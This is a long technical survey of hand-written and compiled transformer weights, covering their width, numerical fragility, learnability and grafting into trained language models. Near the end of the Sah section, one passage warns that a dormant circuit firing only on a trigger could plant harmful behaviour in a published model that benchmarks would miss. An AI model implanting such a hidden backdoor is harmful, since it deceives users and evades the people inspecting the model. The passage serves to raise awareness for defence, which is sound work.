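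These results offer little to anyone compiling small programs today. The proof by Hänni and colleagues, for inputs that are not in superposition, needs on the order of (log *m*)⁸ neurons. For 1,000 variables that is about five million, ten times as many as in the obvious design, and permitting only a small error raises the number further. Adler and Shavit's recipe assumes that at most two inputs are on at once. Allowing *v* inputs multiplies the size by *v* × 2^*v* × log *m*, and for ten inputs *v* × 2^*v* alone exceeds 10,000. Both theories cover only yes-or-no variables.

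Li and colleagues show that the width also depends on what counts as correct. They store *m* variables in random directions, turn on *k* of them and give every pair its own threshold neuron that reads the shared stream. The table applies their formulas to a million variables, or about 500 billion pairs, with ten variables on. The formulas become exact only for large *k*, so these widths are approximate.

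| Requirement | Threshold halfway | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of errors close to zero | 2,580 | 1,520 |
| Every answer right on nearly every input | 2,190 | 1,370 |

The second requirement is easier to meet because the pairs share variables. An unlucky reading makes many answers wrong at once, so it adds a lot to the average number of errors, but it rarely happens. A pair with one variable on scores about 1, and a pair with both on scores about 2. Very few pairs have both on, so raising the threshold above 1.5 prevents more errors than it causes. As the number of variables grows much faster than the number that are on, the largest width grows to eight times the smallest.

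### Known programs in ordinary-looking weights

Compiled networks can also mislead researchers who test interpretability tools on them. A tool may do well only because most of the weights are zero and every variable has its own dimensions. Compressing the residual stream does not fix this, since parts that are entirely zero stay in the network. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, therefore train new networks to carry out a compiled program with more natural weights.

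Strict interchange intervention training matches each working part of the compiled network to a part of a new network. In the fraction program, for example, the input x a c x gives the flags 1, 0, 0, 1, and c x x a gives 0, 1, 1, 0. Training runs both networks on the first input but swaps in the flags from the second. The compiled network then returns 0, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, and the new network must return the same after the same swap in its matching part. A network that read the tokens directly, without using the flags, would fail. Training also swaps the outputs of parts that have no match and penalises any change in the answer. A third penalty applies to wrong answers when nothing is swapped.

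InterpBench has 86 networks, 85 of them from Tracr programs. The 16 main Tracr-based networks passed both swapping tests every time on held-out inputs. In the example that Gupta and colleagues plot, the weights are distributed much like those of a normally trained network. But the networks match their programs less completely than the perfect scores suggest. When Gupta and colleagues set the outputs of unassigned parts to zero instead of swapping them, some answers changed, and in one network a single such part affected every answer. Swapping cannot detect a part that adds the same amount on every input.

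The method also fails often. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) reports an attempt to add 30 more programs. One program took too long to compile, and 21 of the trained networks did not reproduce their program. Sun and Toneva used the same technique for their permutation checkers. Their 600 networks all exceeded 96 per cent accuracy, but a compiled program is meant to be right every time.

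The networks in InterpBench have up to four heads per layer, where Tracr usually needs one or two, so that some heads can go unused. Each network also does only one task, which Gupta and colleagues say involves too few variables to show superposition.

### How much of the waste is avoidable

The adders on AdderBoard are the clearest evidence that hand-set weights need not be wasteful. The smallest hand-set network has ten parameters, far fewer than the best trained one, while a lookup table for two ten-digit numbers would need 10²⁰ neurons. The hand-set adders are small because their designers used the fact that the whole sum fits into one number. ALTA's rules and Loom's binary addresses also save room by using what the designer knows about the operation.

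Tracr uses a general encoding that works for any condition between two variables and any function of them, so it needs a table with room for all of them. A compiler that recognised additions and equality tests could choose a smaller encoding for each, as compilers for ordinary processors do, and could free dimensions after use. Nothing in the theory prevents this, so most of the extra room the encoding takes seems to be the result of unfinished engineering.

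The room that exactness takes is harder to reduce. If a head sees the whole input, as Tracr's heads do by default, selecting all earlier positions with exactly equal weight takes nearly as many dimensions as there are positions, whether a person, a compiler or training sets the weights. Guaranteeing the right output for every possible input takes even more room. Adler and Shavit cite a result that if one layer could compute ANDs with noticeably fewer neurons than outputs, with no limit on how many inputs are on, a widely used conjecture in complexity theory would be false. Trained networks can be smaller partly because they don't have to be right on every input.

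The remaining extra size depends on what the designer knows. Dugan and colleagues' constructed fact stores were much larger than trained ones, mainly because they used random numbers. The designers had no better rule for choosing those numbers, and a list of facts has no property like the one that lets a network do addition in little room.

Training does not guarantee compact weights either. *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) describes small networks that had to compute 100 features with fewer than 100 neurons. When trained on the usual squared error, they learned half of the features perfectly and ignored the rest. When trained on the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large mistakes more heavily, they learned all 100 about equally well. They could do this only by sharing neurons between features.

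## Why written weights break, and why training does not find them

Written weights take more room than they need, and they also break easily. Rounding can spoil the arithmetic, an input can fall outside the range the designer planned for, and further training can ruin weights that worked. Known techniques deal with the first two problems, but attempts to train written networks further have mostly failed.

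### How far apart the scores must be

RASP programs assume hard attention, which softmax only approximates. Suppose a head should read one position out of *n*, and that position's score is higher than every other score by at least *g*. Softmax then gives each of the *n* − 1 wrong positions at most *e*^(−*g*) times the weight of the right one, so together they get at most (*n* − 1)*e*^(−*g*) of the attention. *Universal Approximation with Softmax Attention* (2025) proves this bound and uses it to show that keeping the error below ε requires a gap of at least ln((*n* − 1)/ε). For 1,000 positions and an error of 0.001, that is ln(999,000), or about 13.8.

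The copying head from the first section had a gap of 10, which was ample for three positions and keeps the error below 0.001 for up to 23. Among 1,000 positions, the head would put 4.3 per cent of its attention in the wrong places, and if those places held zeros, it would write 6.70 instead of 7. A larger gap fixes this, and the necessary gap grows only with the logarithm of the length. Keeping the error below 0.001 for a million positions takes a gap of 20.7.

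Still, any fixed gap fails at some length. According to *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* (2024), a designer who wants one network to handle inputs of every length must scale up the scores as the input grows, use rounding, use position values that grow without limit, or use a normalisation step that can amplify tiny differences. Otherwise, the margin between a "yes" and a "no" must shrink as inputs get longer.

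The bound describes the worst case, in which every wrong position scores almost as high as it is allowed to. Percepta's keys do better because the score drops with the square of the distance from the right address, so the neighbouring addresses score 1 less and the next ones 4 less. If the designer multiplies all the scores by *s*, the wrong addresses together get about 2*e*^(−*s*) of the attention, however large the memory is. A factor of 7.6 is enough for an error of 0.001. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a collection of hand constructions, notes that this kind of lookup needs no maximum length.

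The same collection gives two ways to remove the remaining error. If the stored values are all 0 or 1, the next MLP can round the head's output, so the head can be off by as much as a quarter. For 1,000 positions, this lowers the necessary gap to 9. Alternatively, the designer can make the gap so large that the computer rounds *e*^(−*g*) to zero, which makes softmax identical to hard attention. In 32-bit arithmetic, that takes a gap of about 104.

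When a head should average several positions, multiplying its scores by a very large factor removes the wrong positions but also magnifies small differences between the right ones. Suppose two positions should both score 1, but a small error makes one of them 0.99. Tracr multiplies scores by 100, so they become 100 and 99, and softmax splits the attention 73 to 27 instead of evenly.

### Rounding over long runs

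In 32-bit arithmetic, each operation can introduce a relative error of up to about 6 × 10⁻⁸. One such error is harmless, but later layers can enlarge it. For each part of a transformer, the *Cookbook* bounds the outgoing error by a constant times the incoming error. In a loop, the constant applies on every pass. If each pass multiplies the error by 1.1, an initial error of 6 × 10⁻⁸ grows to about 0.01 after 128 passes. With a factor of 1.2, it grows to about 800.

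Lehmann designed a network for language models to fill with weights, and one of its layers runs 128 times. When Lehmann ran 60 written networks in a faster, less precise arithmetic mode of graphics cards, 11 chose different moves, and 355 of the 3,666 moves tested changed. A less faithful implementation of one network, which searches outwards across the grid, gave output scores that were off by up to 10.6. Lehmann attributes the sensitivity to large weights and to calculations that rely on two big numbers cancelling exactly.

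Rounding differences build up in trained networks too. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) compared a language model, TinyLlama, in two 16-bit number formats. The difference between the two residual streams grew steadily from 0.002 at the start to 0.92 after 22 layers. Such differences matter less in a language model, which often has several acceptable next words, than in a processor, where one wrong bit makes the result wrong.

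The standard remedy is to round values back to whole numbers before the errors grow. Loom's last layer does this by rounding the memory to +1 or −1 on every pass. *Latest Exact Match Attention* (2026) avoids the errors with a construction that uses only numbers the format can store exactly, so the computer's run matches the mathematical one however long it lasts. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes hard-attention networks whose weights are all −1, 0 or 1, as are nearly all their intermediate values.

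A designer who cannot keep the values as whole numbers can sometimes prove that the error stays small. One hand-written carry circuit can make a mistake if its error reaches 0.5, and Sah proved that the error never exceeds 0.15 in 32-bit arithmetic. In a 16-bit format, even if the circuit adds up its terms in 32 bits, the proven bound stays below 0.5 only for values up to 28, but the circuit has to handle values up to 81.

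### Inputs the program does not cover

Tracr's network for computing the fraction of x's so far has index entries for only five positions. Suppose someone runs it on the six letters x a c x a x and leaves all five index entries at zero for the last letter. The query for that letter is then zero, so every score is zero, including the score for the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token. The head averages the flags of the BOS token and all six letters, and writes 3/7, or 0.43, instead of the correct 3/6, or 0.5. Nothing in the output indicates an error, because 0.43 is a plausible answer.

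ALTA's interpreter runs a program step by step without compiling it, and stops with an error if a step uses an undefined value, such as the output of a head that found no match. The compiled network has no such check and keeps calculating with whatever numbers the head produced.

A designer of weights can insert such checks, as ordinary compilers can. In the fraction network, one neuron could compute 1 minus the sum of the five index entries and replace negative results with zero. It would fire only at a position without an index, and its output could mark the answer as invalid. Such a check catches only the failures the designer anticipated.

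Trained networks also fail outside a limited range of inputs, though nobody sets that range deliberately. In *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability*, Zavoral, Variš and Bojar (2024) trained small transformers to copy strings made from two letters, to swap the two letters, and to reverse the strings. RASP programs of one to three lines can do each of these tasks. Networks trained on strings of 31 to 40 letters began to fail as soon as the strings were longer than 40, and error rates quickly approached 100 per cent. When copying or swapping, they mostly wrote correct letters but stopped too early.

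Written weights can cover a wider range of inputs than trained ones. When Lehmann shuffled the colours in the puzzle game, the network that Lehmann had trained on every level and visual style went from solving 90 per cent of attempts to solving 26 per cent. The networks that GPT-6 Astra wrote did no worse after the shuffle. Most of their colour detectors treat many colours alike, while the trained detectors learned a different pattern for each colour.

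### Noise and further training

If training could refine written weights, a designer could write a rough solution and leave the details to gradient descent. Lehmann tested whether it could, using 18 networks that GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra had written for six of the game families.

Lehmann first tested the networks by adding a small random number to every weight, in proportion to the typical size (the root mean square) of the weights in the same matrix. Without noise, the networks solved 51 per cent of attempts on new levels. They solved 31 per cent with noise of one ten-millionth and 5 per cent with noise of one ten-thousandth. When Lehmann added noise only to the nonzero weights, success with the smallest amount of noise fell only to 45 per cent, so much of the damage came from adding noise to the zeros. A zero means that two parts of the network have no connection, and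 noise creates tens of thousands of faint connections at once. The networks whose layout the language models had chosen themselves withstood noise better, falling from 95 to 72 and then 44 per cent.

Written weights are even more fragile when they have to cancel exactly. Suppose a neuron computes 1,000,000*x* − 1,000,000*y* to test whether two values are equal. If one of the weights changes by a ten-millionth of its value, the result is off by 0.1 when *x* and *y* are both 1, and a later weight of 100 increases that error to 10.

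The second test was further training with PPO, which learns from points earned in play. Success fell from 50 per cent to 1 per cent over 300,000 steps of play, with most of the loss by the first check at 16,000 steps. By then PPO had changed the weights by only about one ten-thousandth of their overall size. A random change of the same size did as much damage, so a change this small was enough to break the networks, whether or not it was towards a better strategy.

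Lehmann also tried gentler training. One version changed only the nonzero weights and penalised departures from the original way of playing, and ended at 8 to 10 per cent. Plain gradient descent with very small steps ended at 22 to 25 per cent. Across the 132 combinations of game, writer, training method and reward that Lehmann compared, training the written network never beat both the untouched written network and PPO from an ordinary starting point.

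Lehmann then asked the language models for weights that would still work with noise of one thousandth. The table shows the percentage of attempts on new levels that succeeded.

| Writer | Request | No noise | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | ordinary | 63 | 35 | 24 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | noise-robust | 60 | 59 | 59 | 59 | 53 | 10 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | ordinary | 56 | 26 | 14 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
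| GPT-6.1 Sol | noise-robust | 48 | 48 | 48 | 48 | 41 | 4 |

Claude Opus 5.5 did not manage to write robust weights. The other two wrote weights that were fragile to noise largely because of how they had encoded the solution, and they could remove most of that fragility by giving up 3 to 8 points.

PPO still ruined the robust networks, whose success fell from 48 to 10 per cent after the first update. That update changed their weights by about 0.1 per cent overall, compared with 0.003 per cent for the ordinary networks. In the matrix it affected most, it changed the robust weights by about 1 per cent, ten times the noise they could withstand. The relative change was probably larger because the robust networks avoid very large weights, so a step of the same absolute size changes them proportionally more.

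This is weaker evidence against training written networks than it may seem. The written networks worked well on only three or four of the six game families. PPO also did badly on these games from ordinary starting weights, succeeding in at most 2 per cent of attempts even when Lehmann added a reward for progress towards a solution. Lehmann suggests repeating the test on tasks with frequent rewards, where such fine-tuning works well. He did not try fine-tuning on examples of good moves.

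Training from random weights also failed. Lehmann kept the layouts that Astra had designed for the 20 game families, replaced the weights with random ones, and trained the networks to imitate an expert player. The trained networks succeeded in 1 per cent of attempts, compared with 89 per cent for Astra's weights. They could not learn the training levels either, though the same method had taught Lehmann's own fixed network nearly all of them.

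Many of Astra's layouts are hard to train because most of their weights start with no gradient. In 9 of the 20 networks, the share was at least 99 per cent. These designs typically use min(ReLU(*x*), 1), which turns a number into a yes or a no. It gives 0 for every negative *x* and 1 for every *x* above 1, so unless *x* lies between 0 and 1, a small change to the weights that produce it has no effect. Astra could set those weights directly, but gradient descent can adjust a weight only when a small change to it affects the output.

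### Algorithms that training misses

Shaw and colleagues studied the same problem with parity. They used the two step-by-step ALTA programs described earlier. One finds each left neighbour by its index number (absolute positions), and the other looks one place to the left (relative positions). A third program needs only one layer. It counts the ones with a single head, and an MLP rule for each count outputs odd or even.

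All three compiled networks were right every time. Shaw and colleagues then trained networks on strings of up to 20 bits and tested them on strings of 21 to 40 bits. In one experiment, they ran each program on the training strings, recorded every variable before and after every layer, and trained the MLP to reproduce those values. The compiler supplied the rest of the network. In the other experiment, they trained transformers in the usual way, on inputs and answers alone.

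| Training | Longer strings with at most 20 ones | Strings with more than 20 ones |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised steps, absolute positions | fails | fails |
| Supervised steps, relative positions | works | works |
| Supervised steps, count and look up | works | fails |
| Inputs and answers only | works in part | fails |

Shaw and colleagues predicted the outcomes of the supervised experiments without training anything. They removed from each program every rule and condition that made no difference on the training strings, then checked whether what remained still worked on longer strings. The counting program has a rule for 21 ones, but no string of 20 bits can trigger it, so a model can fit the training data without it. The program with relative positions needs only seven rules, and short strings use them all.

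They also proved a result about the compiled MLP weights, using a training objective that penalises large weights as well as errors. If the training examples use every rule and condition, the weights are a local optimum, in the sense that changing any single weight makes the objective worse. If the examples leave any rule or condition unused, the weights are not a local optimum in this sense. The theorem does not guarantee that gradient descent will reach the compiled weights in either case.

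Ordinary training did not find the seven-rule solution. Its results were similar to those of the counting program, which needs 31 rules after the same pruning. Shaw and colleagues therefore doubt that transformers tend to learn the program with the fewest rules, and suggest that transformers may tend to learn the one with the fewest layers.

A very small written solution can also be hard to learn. In the Game of Life, each cell of a grid is alive or dead. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. A designer can write this rule into a network by adding twice the number of live neighbours to the cell's own value (1 or 0). The cell is alive at the next step if the total is 5, 6 or 7, which four neurons can test. A convolutional network applies the same few weights at every cell. *It's Hard for Neural Networks to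 Learn the Game of Life* (Jacob Springer and Garrett Kenyon, 2021), which Lehmann cites, reports that a minimal convolutional network can run the game exactly, but that networks of that size rarely learn it.

### Predicting what training will find

Researchers have used RASP to predict which algorithms transformers learn. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) proposed the RASP-Generalization Conjecture, which gives three conditions under which a transformer trained on short inputs is likely to work on longer ones.

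1. A single transformer can do the task at every length.
2. Someone can write the solution as a short program in RASP-L, a restricted version of RASP that leaves out some operations on position numbers.
3. The training data are varied enough that no shorter RASP-L program fits them and then fails on longer inputs.

One example is counting from one number to another. Given 2 and 5, the model must write 2 3 4 5 and stop. A short program does this at any length by reading the last number written, stopping if it equals the target, and otherwise writing the next number. Models trained on sequences of up to 50 numbers were almost perfect on sequences of 100.

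Zhou and colleagues trained transformers on several tasks and tested them on inputs ten tokens longer than the training inputs. The models succeeded on tasks for which the researchers could write a short RASP-L program and failed on the others, including parity and addition. The researchers then changed the format of parity and addition so that a short program existed, for example by having the model write down intermediate steps. Transformers trained on the new formats worked on longer inputs.

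The conjecture is a rule of thumb about behaviour, and Zhou and colleagues do not claim that the trained weights resemble the compiled ones. It also depends on human ingenuity, since a task counts as hard if the researchers found no short program for it, and someone else might find one. Zavoral and colleagues' transformers failed at copying and reversing, which have very short RASP programs. These failures may not contradict the conjecture, because Zavoral and colleagues trained on a narrow range of lengths and used a different type of transformer. The results of Huang and colleagues fit the conjecture better. They translated trained transformers back into a form of RASP and recovered short programs only from models that worked on longer inputs.

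The parity results also fit. The seven-rule program needs a loop, which RASP-L does not have, and Zhou and colleagues had ruled out the counting program as hard to learn. By Shaw and colleagues' test, a limited set of short strings always leaves some of the counting program's rules unused.

Later theory uses C-RASP, the counting version of RASP. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues ask how many examples a transformer needs to learn a C-RASP program. They consider an idealised learner that draws weights at random until the network gets every training example right. If a small network implements the program, a large one behaves the same way when a limited share of the large network's weights take particular values, whatever the rest are. The fewer weights the program fixes, the more likely a random draw is to implement it.

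In their bound, the number of examples grows with the number of layers times the width, whereas a count of all the weights would give layers times the width squared. The number is still large. For the bracket checker, suppose the program's own network is 20 entries wide, and the learner has seven layers, a width of 100 and 256 possible values for each weight. The formula then gives about 41 million strings for an error below 1 per cent. Weiss and colleagues trained a small transformer on the same task with 50,000 strings and reached 99.3 per cent accuracy. The theorem therefore helps explain why small programs are easier to learn, but it does not predict how many examples real training takes.

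### Writing, training, or both

None of this makes a written network worse at its job unless someone changes it. Ordinary software also fails if someone alters its instructions at random, and programmers do not see that as a flaw in writing software. Many written weights do not change when converted to a less precise 16-bit format, because it represents zeros, small whole numbers and powers of two exactly, though arithmetic with those weights may still involve rounding.

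Training's failures are, if anything, a reason to write weights by hand, since people could write the parity program that ordinary training did not find. But these tasks weaken the argument, because every algorithm in this comparison also has a short ordinary program.

The evidence counts more heavily against combining hand-writing with training, and so bears on the combination test. It mainly concerns one method, in which someone writes the weights and then lets PPO change all of them. Other combinations have worked. Friedman and colleagues wrote the attention patterns of a reversing program by hand and let training find the rest. Shaw and colleagues also fixed everything except the MLP. Dugan and colleagues trained a transformer around a fact-storing MLP they had built. In each case the written part stayed fixed while gradient descent adjusted the other weights.

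Training can also come before the weights are written. *LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* describes a small network that is first trained under limits on its width and on the number of inputs to each neuron. These limits keep its calculations exact in the host model's number format, so that a compiler can then write the network into the host. Lehmann mentions an older approach, KBANN (1994), in which Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik turned logical rules into a network's layout and the starting weights for training.

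If the written part is kept fixed, gradient descent cannot correct a mistake in it and can only adjust the trained parts to compensate. If the designer misunderstood the task, or the task changes, someone has to find the error and write the fixed part again.

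## Placing exact circuits inside trained language models

A hand-written circuit can be useful without further training if a trained network supplies its inputs and uses its outputs. A language model is the natural choice for that network because it may discuss a tax bill fluently but get the sum wrong. Researchers have therefore put calculators, processors and a second language model into the weights of trained models, called hosts, mostly since October 2026.

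### Obstacles inside the host

The copying head in the first section had almost the whole residual stream to itself. A trained model uses every direction of its stream, so a new circuit has nowhere free to write. Sah proved that clearing some directions without retraining always loses information, and tested how much this matters on IBM's Granite 4.2, a language model with 3.7 billion weights. With room cleared inside the existing stream, an arithmetic circuit got 97.5 per cent of its answers right, but the model's perplexity on ordinary text rose from 14 to 1,743. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens among which a model is choosing.)

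Normalisation is the second obstacle, because in large models it rescales values by a factor that varies more than 250-fold between tokens or layers. A circuit that stores a 7 may read back 7 in one place and 0.03 in another. The copying head failed when a single unrelated entry grew to 100.

Many language models also run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that keeps eight significant binary digits. It can represent every whole number up to 256, but 257 needs nine digits, so the computer rounds it to 256. The gaps between available values widen as numbers grow. Around 347,586 they reach 2,048, and the computer stores that number as 348,160. The 36-parameter adder described earlier would be useless in such a model because it holds a whole sum as one number.

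Tokenization is another difficulty. Granite has tokens for one, two and three digits, so there are 51 ways to split numbers of up to six digits. The circuit has to line up the digits correctly whether 347586 is split into 347 and 586 or into 3, 475 and 86.

### Training the host around a fixed part

Weng and colleagues (2024) avoided most of this by keeping compiled networks outside the host's stream. *Don't Train It, Write It* (Rivadeneira Quintero, 2026) describes how their method turns rules written in RASP into separate modules, each of which takes over the language model's output whenever its rule applies. Accuracy does not fall as the numbers get longer. According to Sah, gradient descent trains the adapters that join the modules to the host. *Algorithmic Language Models with Neurally Compiled Libraries* (Saldyt and Kambhampati, 2024) objects that the module writes out the answer directly,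 so the host cannot use the result in a longer computation, which limits the method to very simple problems.

Tracr-Injection (Vergara-Browne and Soto, 2025) puts the program inside the host but does not keep the compiled weights. It fine-tunes all the weights of GPT-2, an early language model, on examples of the task, with a penalty that pulls part of the residual stream towards the compiled network's values. Gradient descent therefore sets all the host's final weights, much as in InterpBench, so the compiler's guarantee of a right answer on every input does not carry over.

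*Compiling to transformers* (2026) describes a method that keeps the compiled weights and trains the rest of the network. Earlier compilers needed the whole algorithm in advance, but the paper's language, Cajal, allows free variables, which are names whose values the program leaves open. A program could reverse its input if some condition holds and leave the rest of the network to compute the condition. The experiments placed a conditional reverse program in one attention head, and the surrounding transformer learned to use it through gradient descent. Cajal's compiler has a proof of correctness. The goal was to test interpretability tools on trained networks whose mechanism researchers partly know, so the transformers were not general language models.

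Saldyt and Kambhampati proposed adding memory, registers and a library of compiled programs to a full language model, Meta's LLaMA 3. One of the model's middle layers picks a program and gives it the inputs. Every step is differentiable, so gradient descent can train the model on final answers alone, without examples of correct tool calls. A mask can keep the compiled programs unchanged during training. Even with a perfect program in the library, the model must still recognise when to use it and extract the right inputs from the text. Saldyt and Kambhampati call this the parsing/selection problem, and it also arises when a model uses an external calculator. Their experiments are preliminary and use small transformers on simple tasks.

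### Sah's grafts

Sah's method uses no training. A compiler reads the host model's configuration, its vocabulary and some typical sizes of its residual stream vectors, then computes the weights of a circuit that adds, subtracts and multiplies.

The method makes room for the circuit by widening the stream. Granite's stream has 2,560 entries, and the graft adds 1,140 that only the circuit reads and writes. The new entries still affect the old ones through normalisation, which now averages over all 3,700 entries. Many of these are close to zero, so the average falls and every old entry comes out about 20 per cent too large. Sah corrects this by multiplying the old entries by √(2,560/3,700), or 0.83. Without the correction, Granite's score on a set of science questions fell from 76.7 to 57.5 per cent, and the score of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B, whose stream the graft doubles, fell from 92.7 to 38.5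 per cent.

The circuit keeps a reference entry of 1 beside its numbers so that it can undo rescaling. Normalisation multiplies both by the same factor, so a 7 and its reference may arrive as 0.07 and 0.01, and dividing one by the other gives back 7. This division is beyond a single neuron, but a row of gated neurons can do it if the input weights grow by a factor of about 1.7 from each neuron to the next. Neurons at the low end of the row have tiny inputs and add almost nothing, while those at the high end have inputs so strongly negative that their gates shut, so only a few neurons in between contribute. If normalisation makes both numbers ten times smaller, the neurons that contribute are about four places further along the row, and the total stays the same. Over a 250-fold range of scales, the circuit recovered a stored 7 with an error of at most 0.007.

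Granite rotates each query and key by angles that depend on position, so its attention scores depend on the distance between tokens. Sah chose the weights so that a digit at the target distance scores 1 and a digit at any other distance up to 1,024 scores at most −0.355. Positions without a digit score 0, so they receive the attention when the target position has no digit. They contribute nothing, much like the beginning-of-sequence token in Tracr.

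The table gives the results in per cent. The comparison method, LoRA, is a common form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights, here on 12,800 arithmetic examples. The second row shows how often the model gave a result in the middle of a sentence and then continued the sentence.

| Test | Granite | Granite, LoRA | Granite, graft | Qwen | Qwen, LoRA | Qwen, graft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
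| Arithmetic, up to six digits | 24.7 | 42.2 | 96.7 | 73.7 | 61.7 | 99.7 |
| Arithmetic within a sentence | 26 | 0 | 98 | 42 | 0 | 100 |
| School maths problems in words | 73.2 | – | 74.2 | 75.6 | – | 76.4 |
| 4,392 reasoning questions | 56.5 | – | 56.9 | 66.1 | – | 66.4 |

LoRA made Qwen's arithmetic worse, but it had only 400 training steps, so the comparison does not show what a longer or better-designed run could do. Most of Granite's remaining errors came after the calculation, for example when the model added a decimal part to a correct whole number. On a second set of 1,200 problems, the circuit itself began the answer correctly 99.17 per cent of the time in bfloat16, and 100 per cent of the time when Sah ran the circuit in 32-bit arithmetic and left the host model in bfloat16.

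The circuit hardly affected how well the models predicted ordinary text, with perplexity staying at 14.30 for Granite and 9.47 for Qwen. It also never fired on 10,534 texts that contained no arithmetic problem of the right form. About half of these were deliberate near misses, such as dates, decimals and chains of several operations. The circuit does not fire on them because it handles only two whole numbers of up to six digits each, and it multiplies them only if they have at most seven digits in total.

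An early version shows that a correct circuit can still make the model worse. It wrote answers one digit per token, whereas Granite normally writes numbers in chunks of up to three digits. On 60 school maths problems, Granite's score fell from 68 to 37 per cent. In 18 of the 19 problems that Granite newly got wrong, the circuit had calculated correctly, but the model then misread the string of single digits as a decimal or as separate numbers. Once Sah made the circuit write the usual chunks, the score rose to 70 per cent.

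The circuit in Granite has 1.33 million nonzero weights and the one in Qwen has 2.39 million, less than 0.06 per cent of each host model's weights. But in the standard format, the wider matrices double Granite's memory use and multiply Qwen's by 2.4, and nearly all of the added memory stores zeros. Special code that stores only the nonzero blocks reduces the increase to 16 per cent for Granite and 34 per cent for Qwen.

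Sah also warns that someone could use such a circuit, which has no effect until triggered, to graft a harmful behaviour into a published model. Ordinary benchmarks would not reveal it unless they happened to contain the trigger. Finding it would require inspecting the weights, for example for blocks with no connection to the rest.

### Processors and a storyteller in Qwen

*Qwenputer* (Agrawal, 2026) describes a complete processor inside Qwen3.5-4B, rather than a calculator circuit that does one job. The processor uses the RISC-V instruction set and runs programs written in C and MicroPython, and Qwen calls it for exact arithmetic.

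The memory uses Qwen3.5's Gated DeltaNet layers, which make up three of every four layers and keep a running table instead of attending to earlier tokens. At each token, such a layer looks up a row of the table and adds the difference between a new value and the old one. If the row holds 8 and the new value is 5, the layer at full strength adds −3, and the row then holds exactly 5. The circuit can therefore overwrite its memory, which Percepta's machine can't do because it can only add to its trace.

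The processor runs entirely in the model's own forward passes, and Agrawal stresses that it is not a plugin, a tool or a sandbox. But its layers sit in front of Qwen's own, and Rivadeneira Quintero notes that Qwen calls it through its tool-call format. *Qwen3.5-4B-Qwenputer*, the model page by divagr1925 (Agrawal's account), lists nine billion parameters for the merged model, compared with 4.2 billion for Qwen alone.

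Others soon copied the idea. Willison (2026) reports that Drew Breunig used two short prompts to have Claude Opus 5.5 compile the processor of a Nintendo Entertainment System into the same host model. The resulting model runs Super Mario Bros very slowly.

Agrawal's next version, QwenPU, has a vector unit, which works on several numbers at once. It can run a tiny language model, stories260K, as a C program. QwenPU runs this inner model one instruction at a time, so the host generates thousands of tokens for every character of the story. To reduce this computation, Chawla and Dhiman (2026), in *LM²*, compile an inner model's layers directly into layers added to the host, so one pass through the network produces one character.

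For this they trained a new inner model within the limits mentioned earlier, which keep its arithmetic exact in bfloat16. Each hidden neuron outputs 1 if a sum reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise, which two ReLU neurons in the host can compute, as in Loom. The sum may take at most 512 consecutive values, because the compiler can then arrange the calculation so that nothing exceeds 256. In the second and third layers, for example, every weight is −1, 0 or 1, and no neuron reads more than 500 inputs. The model sees only the last 16 characters, but it can also look up in Gated DeltaNet tables which character last followed a given short context.

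| | QwenPU | LM² |
|---|---|---|
| Host | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-0.8B |
| Host tokens per character of story | about 25,000 | 1 |
| Size of the merged model | 26.7 GB | 18.1 GB |
| Bits per character on unseen stories | 0.894 | 1.145 |

Fewer bits per character mean better predictions. At 0.894 bits, a model typically gives the right next character a probability of 54 per cent, and at 1.145 bits, 45 per cent. Chawla and Dhiman note that the stories lose track of their characters within a few sentences. The token counts do not measure speed, because an LM² token covers about 1.26 million operations of its inner model and a QwenPU token covers about six. LM² has the smaller file because its host model is smaller. In a version with Qwen3.5-4B, LM² takes about 56 GB, twice as much as QwenPU.

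As with Sah's files, this one is large mainly because the circuit widens the host model's stream, which enlarges every one of Qwen's own matrices. Here the 0.8B host's stream grows from 1,024 entries to 5,632. Qwen3.5-0.8B by itself takes about 1.6 GB at two bytes per weight, and the storyteller's 5.7 million small integers would fit into a few megabytes as a separate file. While the story is running, the circuit mutes Qwen's layers. A faster mode skips them altogether and produces 85 to 90 characters a second, compared with about seven in an earlier build that sent every character through the whole network.

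### An agent that writes new skills

GPT-6 Astra's repair of Qwen removed a behavior that masked an ability the model already had. Rivadeneira Quintero asked whether an AI agent could write new abilities into a host model that lacked them. The agent, Claude Code running Claude Opus 5.5, could inspect the weights freely but could run the host only 50 times, with up to 512 prompts per run. It could not use backpropagation or fit weights to example answers. The hosts were Qwen2.5-1.5B and Google's Gemma 3 1B.

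The agent added attention heads and MLP neurons inside existing layers, without widening the residual stream. Almost every group of additions has its output multiplied by a gate that is exactly zero unless the prompt has the form of the task, so the stream is unchanged for other text. When the gate opens, the host's own answer is not needed. The hosts ran in 32-bit arithmetic and the exact parts in 64-bit, which removed the problem with bfloat16.

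Four of the skills came from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tests. In one of them, people swap objects several times and the model has to work out who ends up with what. The table shows Qwen's scores in per cent on the public test questions, which the agent never saw.

| Task | Qwen, direct answer | Qwen, best result with written reasoning | With the added module |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow five swapped objects | 17.6 | 16.8 | 99.6 |
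| Decide who tells the truth in a chain of claims | 52.8 | 83.6 | 100 |
| Decide whether directions lead back to the start | 57.2 | 80.8 | 100 |
| Evaluate a true-or-false expression | 83.6 | 87.2 | 100 |

The last two rows leave out three of the ten sessions, which hit a 12-hour limit without producing a module. A manual from earlier sessions already contained a working design for the first two tasks. For the last two, it described only what to compute, and the agent devised the circuit.

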